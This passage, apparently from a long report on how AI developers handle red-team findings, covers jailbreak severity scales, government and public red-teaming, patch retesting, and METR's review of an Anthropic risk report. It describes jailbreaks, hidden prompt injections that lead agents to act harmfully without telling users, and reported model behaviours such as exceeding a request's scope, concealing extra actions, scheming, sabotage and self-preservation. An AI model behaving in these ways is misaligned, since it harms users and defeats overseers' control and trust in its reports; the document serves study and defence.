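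Developers usually rate severity themselves, often by rules that outsiders can't see. Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks in July 2026. Its levels run from 0 to 4 and are calculated from scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could discover it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

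On this scale, a jailbreak can go from severe to trivial within a few years. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

That seems right, but the discoverability score is more questionable. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A tester who stays quiet therefore lowers the rating of her own finding, and perhaps its place in the queue, even though someone else could discover it tomorrow.

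The choice of threshold also affects what a null result means. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, states that four private firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model able to do the task. The statement would be true even if the firms found lesser jailbreaks.

After rating a finding, the company has to give it to someone who can fix it. The bank's leak might come from the model, a filter or the software that looks up balances, and the three teams responsible may each think another team should fix it. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is even harder to assign. Confidentiality agreements in bug bounties often leave it unclear whether the finder may warn the other companies.

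Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of flaws in conventional software, contacted every affected company, and coordinated repairs and publication. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a reporting system for AI flaws that builds on this practice. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports into the center's process, but developers can still choose not to respond.

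Developers decide when to start a repair. The nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and has contacts at others. Even so, in its experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Government tests that led to repairs

Cooperation worked much better in several government tests in 2025. In July, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, apparently by mistake.)

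CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI might have dropped the two flaws if it had rated them separately on the day it found them. This is a good reason to give testers time to follow up findings that look minor. Because the attack had a 50% success rate, a single attempt in the retest would have had an even chance of failing even if OpenAI had done nothing. The chance of five failures in a row would have been only about 3%.

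One business day is fast, but these were partly conventional software flaws, which an engineer can often fix by changing some code. A language model's tendency to give dangerous biological advice doesn't come from any single line of code. OpenAI's work with UK AISI on that problem ran from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week.

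UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. The institute didn't risk a ban because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.

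Both governments' institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of the weaknesses the institutes found and improved its detection of others. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking that jailbreak alone would not have stopped related attacks.

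The companies wrote these accounts themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorse them in a few paragraphs, without figures. Everyone involved had reason to present the work as a success. Still, the companies admitted specific, embarrassing flaws, which makes the accounts more believable than general praise would be.

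### Repairing an instance and repairing a class

With almost every finding, a developer faces the choice Anthropic has between patching a jailbreak and redesigning its safeguards. Suppose a tester sends a bank 20 prompts that made its assistant reveal someone else's balance. The bank installs a patch, reruns the prompts and finds that 19 are now blocked. It then announces that it has fixed 95% of the problem.

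The tester then writes 20 new prompts that use the same idea in different words. The patch blocks only 8.

| Retest | Blocked | Still leaking | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 reported prompts | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 fresh variants | 8 | 12 | 40% |

With only twenty prompts tested, the patch's true success rate on variants could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. But the gap between the two rows is hard to explain by chance. If the patch worked equally well on both sets, a difference this large would occur less than once in 2,000 tries.

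The bank has mostly repaired individual instances of the failure. It could repair the whole class by changing the software so that the assistant can look up only the logged-in customer's account, however a prompt is worded. Developers can't always restrict a chatbot's knowledge this way, because the chemistry that helps a student may also help a poisoner.

A good retest would also run the new prompts on the old version. If that version already blocked 7 of the 20, the patch blocks only one more. The bank should also try some harmless questions, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass any leak test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's models for this trade-off between refusing harmful requests and allowing benign ones. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.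 They allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%.

OpenAI's other results from 2026 look much like the bank's. Its automated attackers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 that, with the safeguards on, succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking exercises. After repairs, the same attack succeeded on none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

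The repairs seem to have gone further by September. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those too. These were mostly OpenAI's retests of its own repairs, so they are weaker evidence than the same results from an outsider.

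Experts may always find some way past a system's safeguards, in which case the effort they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A repair that raises an attacker's work from one hour to 40 is well worth having, even though it would fail a test that measures only whether an attack succeeded.

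### Who should do the retest

The engineers who wrote a patch are badly placed to test it alone. They tend to try the variations they had in mind while writing it, which it is most likely to block, and they want to finish the job. The tester who found the flaw has more reason to look for a way around the patch, especially if a bounty pays her for each new one, but she may keep returning to the idea that worked before.

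A new tester brings different ideas but takes longer to get started. OpenAI prefers to rehire firms that already know its models and policies, and says that these firms' techniques improve from one release to the next. The original tester could check the reported cases and close variants of them, while a new tester attacks the repaired system from scratch.

Whoever retests the system needs cases that the developer hasn't seen. The bank's tester could send 20 working prompts and hold back another 20 until the patch is ready. This delays some information that might help the engineers, so it would be a bad idea if criminals were already emptying accounts. Once the bank has seen the second set, the next retest needs a third.

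Sometimes the outside retest doesn't happen. In April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. According to the model's system card, UK AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside hacking tests. That result is much less reassuring about new jailbreaks than about the ones already found.

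### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Few people have measured what companies repaired after a public audit by outsiders. The best-known measurement concerns Gender Shades, an audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three products that predict a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They tested the products on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

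The companies saw the results before publication and then released new versions. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs to test those versions, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error on all faces, first audit | Error on all faces, follow-up | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
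|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved most for darker-skinned women, the group for which their products had done worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates for this group close to those the three companies had started with. This fits the idea that being named publicly made companies repair their products.

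The comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the named companies to improve. Nobody has earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos on these photographs, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The named companies might also have released better versions anyway. I would be surprised if the publicity had no effect, but two companies make a very small comparison group.

The follow-up also reused the original photographs, so, like the bank's first retest, it can't show how well the repairs worked on new cases. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of faces that it put together itself, and found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's figure was almost five times as high. All these results are for products from 2017 and 2018, so they don't measure the accuracy of current ones.

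### What makes a developer act

Bad publicity is one of several pressures that can lead to a repair. These pressures differ mainly in who sets the developer's deadline.

| Pressure | Who sets the timetable | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The developer | ChatGPT Agent, fixed in one business day | The developer can ignore the report, as xAI apparently did |
| Publication deadline | The tester | Security researchers who publish after a fixed period | Users are exposed if the repair is late |
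| Contract | Both sides, in advance | A customer that can withhold payment until a retest succeeds | Bug bounty contracts mostly bind the tester |
| Regulator | The government | The suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Few regulators have the power or the staff |
| Release that waits on the result | Whoever controls the release | GPT-6 Astra, delayed while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards | The developer usually decides what counts as a pass |

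Goodwill is most likely to lead a company to fix a flaw when the repair is easy and the company wants to keep the tester happy, as was the case with CAISI. It is less reliable when a stranger reports a jailbreak that would take months to fix.

A disclosure deadline helps an outside tester because the developer will be embarrassed if the flaw is published before it is fixed. The CERT Coordination Center usually allows 45 days, and Google's security researchers at Project Zero have long given other companies 90. *FLARE-AI* cites research on conventional software by Arora and colleagues (2010), which found that disclosure greatly accelerated companies' patches. The same pressure should work on AI developers, though jailbreaks may need a different period. A developer can update a chatbot on its own servers for every user at once, which is a reason for a shorter period. But retraining a model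 can take longer than correcting a program, and nobody can recall copies of an open model.

Contracts could do more to get flaws repaired. The bank's contract could let it withhold payment from its supplier until an outside tester had attacked the repaired assistant with new prompts. But in bug bounties, the contract mainly restricts the person who found the flaw. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been resolved. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications.

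Governments can apply the most pressure. The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a hacking-related jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the suspension as brief and driven by export controls. Anthropic then published its severity scale and opened a reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report jailbreaks without a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers.

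Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why this programme is so much more open than the one for weapons. They may be right, but another possible reason is that security professionals have decades of experience in publishing software flaws safely, whereas a leaked recipe for a pathogen can't be patched.

Each day that a release is held back costs the company money, which gives it a strong reason to finish the repair but also a reason to make the test easier. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it improved and tested the safeguards. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without the outside check of the final safeguards, and GPT-5.6 while UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. Waiting for a perfect result might mean never releasing anything, but a company could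 still state in advance what result would stop a launch and let someone else judge whether that result had occurred.

### Keeping quiet about an open flaw

Developers have a good case for delaying publication of a flaw until they have fixed it. Many more people can follow a published jailbreak than could have discovered it. Engineers also need time to check that a repair doesn't block legitimate work. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards leaves out details that could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of the companies, agree that testers should keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret and give developers reasonable time to make repairs.

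That period needs an end because the chance that an attacker independently discovers the flaw grows over time. Suppose the chance is 2% each week. Over 12 weeks of silence it reaches about 21%, still far below the near certainty that attackers would learn of the flaw if it were published. Over a year it rises to about 65%. If silence also removes the developer's reason to hurry, it may protect the company's reputation for longer than it protects the public.

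If a patch stops the reported prompts but few of their variants, publishing those prompts still shows attackers where to look for new ones. A poor repair therefore gives the developer a better argument for secrecy than a good one does. It would make sense to publish the method only after a retest with fresh cases, but to set a date by which the developer must at least disclose that the flaw exists, how serious it is and how long it has been open. These facts wouldn't help an attacker much, and customers could use them to decide whether to keep relying on the product.

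Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give these decisions to an independent clearinghouse. It would rate each report by a common standard, alert every affected developer and the relevant governments, and publish how long each company took to make repairs. This would prevent developers from rating their own flaws and hiding the results. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many of the world's most capable models, so it would need much better security than most nonprofits have.

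## What outside testers add to a company's own testing

A developer's own staff can test a model long before outsiders see it, and they can report any flaws directly to their colleagues. If they do this well, it is fair to ask what outsiders can add.

### The case for testing in-house

Suppose the bank trained its assistant partly on old complaint letters. Its engineers know to check whether the assistant repeats names from those letters, but an outsider would have to guess. The engineers can also rerun the check every evening as the assistant changes, and fix a leak before anyone outside the bank hears about it.

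Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its own staff trained the model further to see how dangerous a criminal could make it in biology, hacking and other fields. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations apart from the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such work. The company therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of the advice.

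A company can act on its own test results at once. OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use. In August 2026, after testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. An outside tester with the same result could only have recommended a pause.

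OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October launch after its own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor on both counts. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would go beyond a request without checking back for directions.

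An outsider could easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose an agent finishes a task, also does two things nobody asked for, and mentions neither in its final message. Someone who reads only that message will think the agent did well, but the company's staff can compare the message with a full record of the agent's actions.

OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and had a developer conference coming up. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company's own testers can stop a product the company badly wants to sell.

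### What an internal result leaves out

The decision is weaker evidence about how strict OpenAI usually is. The company confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and Jain's statement gave no scores and did not define the standard. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 missed the standard by a little or a lot, or whether an earlier model with similar scores went on sale. Jain also said OpenAI's bar is "extremely high" for models it ships to users, which leaves open whether staff could keep using this one.

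It was also easy to be cautious in September. Altman had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, and OpenAI was under scrutiny because its experimental models had broken into other organisations' systems. But commercial pressure remained. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed or restricted some releases, but that neither was stopping. Safety staff may find it harder to hold back a product when a rival is taking their employer's customers.

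Even a company under no pressure can share its testers' blind spots. If the same people decide what good behaviour is, train a model to show it and then write the test, the model may pass without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI seems aware of this. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note explaining which alignment tests it had built after training and how one test that tempts the model to misbehave was related to the training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

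In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters for dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had access to its own filters the whole time, so access alone was evidently not enough to find the gap. It deserves credit for publishing the mistake, since outsiders might never have learned of it otherwise.

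Readers of a company's results usually can't find such mistakes themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Hiring outsiders only partly solves this. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, including work that an outside tester produced with them, and the tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

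### METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report

In early 2026, METR had a chance to check Anthropic's reasoning in detail. Anthropic had published a report in February arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that an AI able to do researchers' jobs might speed up work on more powerful AI, or on weapons, beyond anyone's control.

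Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and concluded that the risk was low in all of them. Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of Anthropic's older tests that they could not settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose questions Anthropic had shared privately.

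The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

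Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

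Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose eight of 16 employees think a model meets a threshold and eight think it doesn't, and two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The survey still comes out at eight to eight, because the mistakes cancel. If the company then questions only the eight who said yes, it corrects the two mistakes in that group but misses the two in the other, and the result becomes six to ten.

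METR graded each of its objections. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

| Objection | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered any chance from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Employees may be bad at judging what AI can do for their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it | Significant |
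| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would provide an early warning for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original review only) |
| Anthropic questioned only staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
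| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor (original review only) |

The third objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Progress could still become dangerously fast if people only chose the direction of research and AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the model having been used for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

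This is a reasonable position, but the second piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) also had evidence from after the release when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without incident, which is evidence a company doesn't have when deciding whether to launch.

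METR sent Anthropic a draft of its objections and expected Anthropic to correct the report in two places, by acknowledging that one person had never answered and by adding the missing word "modest". It therefore prepared an updated review without the two matching objections. It kept the other seven because better wording could not fix a survey that had already ended. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

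Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing from it. METR would like future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic had disclosed the five unexpected answers when it released Opus 4.6, so a hostile critic working from published documents could have noticed them. That critic could not have found the most damaging details, the missing answer and the survey's wording, which came from a tester Anthropic had trusted with its files.

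The weak survey would have mattered more for a stronger model. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

Rivals have the expertise to find faults in a developer's models and an obvious interest in doing so, but developers rarely give them access. In the summer of 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the tests could run.

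OpenAI (2025) published the results for Claude. A summary of Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, covers the OpenAI models.

| | OpenAI testing Anthropic | Anthropic testing OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, self-preservation, sabotage |
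| Good results | Best of all the models when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions | o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
| Bad results | Refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy; some jailbreaks worked | The other three helped with simulated drug-making and terrorist plots, often with little persuasion |
| Possible unfairness | The automatic scorer made more mistakes about Claude | Claude did much of the scoring; the set-up did not suit OpenAI's reasoning models |

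The companies disagreed in practice about what counts as a good answer. OpenAI criticised Claude for refusing so many factual questions, although it also considers a refusal better than a wrong answer. On one test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but o3 attempted far more questions. Users who want help may prefer o3, but may choose Claude if they can't check the answers.

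There is little sign that rivalry made the tests harsher. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was better aligned than its own, a finding also highlighted in The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI could have embarrassed its rival by publishing uncorrected scores from a jailbreak test, but its staff read through many of Claude's apparent failures and concluded that scoring errors explained most of Claude's gap with OpenAI's reasoning models. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against certain tenants. Claude Opus 4 suggested applying lawful criteria equally to everyone, and the automatic scorer marked this as a failure because it wasn't a flat refusal.

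The tests may even have been too gentle. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions using prompts its red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it expected Claude to do well. A determined opponent would have spent the time looking for Claude's own weaknesses. Designing a test around one company's models doesn't always favor another's, though. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built most of their 13 scheming scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, but in 100 runs of each scenario there was almost no difference between Claude and OpenAI's models.

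Each company also had a reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. The exercise is therefore a poor guide to what a rival would do without such an agreement.

Both companies tested only public models, and OpenAI accessed Claude through the same interface that customers use. Neither tried to assess the other's security, training or decisions about risk. OpenAI did not try to estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so the findings about its models were partly out of date when they were published.

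OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results mostly matched its own findings and research priorities. That may be true, although a company has some reason to claim it already knew about its faults. But OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had tried scenarios outside its usual range, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality.

The companies called the exercise a pilot. Some similar work has continued without the exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The team includes people from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but nobody from OpenAI.

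### When the two sides get different results

Developers sometimes report much better results than outside testers do for the same product. IBM's repaired facial analysis did far better in IBM's own test than in the follow-up to Gender Shades, and DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much closer to American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose. In both cases the two sides used different test material, so they could get different results without either being dishonest. A company's bias often enters through its choice of test material, whether or not anyone intends it.

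A few cases can't establish how much developers overrate their own systems on average, partly because people are more likely to write about disagreements. A proper study would give an internal and an external team the same model, tests and computing budget, and compare what they found.

Outsiders also miss things that a developer later finds. Anthropic, for example, discovered the break-ins that had happened during Irregular's tests. Sometimes outsiders lack the right tools or a working version of the model. UK AISI had no working version of GPT-5.5 with its final safeguards. In the exchange of tests, Anthropic could not write the beginning of an OpenAI model's reply and let the model continue, one of its usual techniques, because OpenAI's public interface did not allow this.

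Outside testers may find no serious problems because they lacked time or tools. Companies still have an incentive to advertise the result, because "independent experts found no serious problems" sounds better than "we found no serious problems", even if the company's own team searched for months and the experts had a week.

### Which flaws each side is likely to find

An outside team can be useful even if it is worse at finding flaws than the developer's own team. Suppose 70% of a model's serious flaws are of kinds its developer expects. The developer's team finds 90% of these but only 10% of the rest. An outside team with less time and access finds 40% of each group. Suppose also that, within each group, the outside team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the developer's team found it.

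| Who tests | Expected flaws found | Unexpected flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's team | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| The outside team | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The developer's team and a second one like it | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| The developer's team and the outside team | 94% | 46% | 80% |

On its own, the second in-house team does much better than the outsiders, but adding it helps less than adding them because it mostly searches where the first team has already looked. These numbers are invented, and the outsiders' advantage depends on their thinking differently from the developer. If they shared the developer's assumptions and found only 5% of the unexpected flaws, the combined figure would be 70%. This is a reason to choose some outsiders who disagree with the company, not only those who get on well with it.

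Insiders are best placed to find flaws that appear during training, in models nobody else can use, or in long records of what an agent did. Their advantage is greatest with very rare failures, which may take millions of runs to find. Invited outsiders are better placed to notice, as METR did, that a company has asked the wrong question or drawn too strong a conclusion from the answer. Uninvited testers can usually examine only the finished product, but they can find out how it treats people its developer didn't have in mind. They can also publicise flaws that insiders know about but have not fixed.

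In this example, outsiders alone would find 40% of the flaws, the company's own staff alone would find 66%, and the two together would find 80%. If only the staff did the testing, the public would also have to take the company's word for how hard the staff had looked and what they had decided to ignore.

When a company publishes internal and outside reviews together, readers can see where they differ. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released it with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the August 2026 report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of that report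 but had not done so when it came out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

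## How open public testing compares

A developer that wants more testers than it can hire can invite the public. Participants usually attack the model with its safeguards on, through much the same interface that customers use. Most are adverse testers, because they win something only if the model fails. Open testing comes in three forms.

| Form | Who takes part | What earns a reward | Who judges |
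|---|---|---|---|
| One-off event | Whoever attends, including beginners | Points or prizes for set tasks | The organisers |
| Prize contest | Anyone who registers online | The most, first or fastest successes | A scoring program, sometimes with human judges for appeals |
| Standing bug bounty | The public, or applicants the developer approves | Each valid flaw, or only the first | The developer |

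### The DEF CON event of 2023

In August 2023, several AI companies supplied their language models for a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public red-teaming event of its kind. Mislove worked in the White House science office, which supported the idea.

Over two and a half days, participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* puts the number of participants at 2,244, which works out to about 73 messages each. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to defame a celebrity and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

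These totals show that many people took part, but provide little information about what they found. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, later published a report on its findings. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's statement that the analysis was independent, although some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, both AI developers. The companies involved also saw the report before publication.

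At DEF CON's second event, participants had the harder task of finding flaws that the model's documentation didn't mention, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. This is a better use of people's time than collecting more examples of a known weakness.

### Anthropic's public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the jailbreak filters that British and American government institutes also tested. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another copy of Claude scored each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards.

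Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants (one of them a team of two) did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four received money. There may have been more than 339 participants, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the count excludes anyone who failed it.

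In an earlier, invitation-only bounty, 183 active participants tried for two months to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype of the system. The reward was up to $15,000, but none of them succeeded. Anthropic's blog post puts their effort at more than 3,000 hours. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

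The two results don't establish whether open access explains why the public succeeded where the invited experts failed, because the tests also differed in other ways. The bounty required answers to ten questions instead of eight, and the prototype was so cautious that it refused many harmless requests.

### Contests on AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for leading developers, ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 invented situations, such as an assistant with access to medical records that must not show one patient's file to another. A program scored each entry, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals.

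According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants broke every model. Attacks hidden in material the agent had to read, such as a web page or email, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a contest limited to these hidden attacks. To succeed, an entry usually had to make the agent do something harmful without letting the user know. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts (one in 200) on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

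| | Anthropic's challenge | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Hidden-attack contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 339 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 1 | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | Over 300,000 chats | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 4 entrants answered every question | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $55,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per attempt | About 18 cents | About 10 cents | About 15 cents |

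### Bounties and contests in 2026

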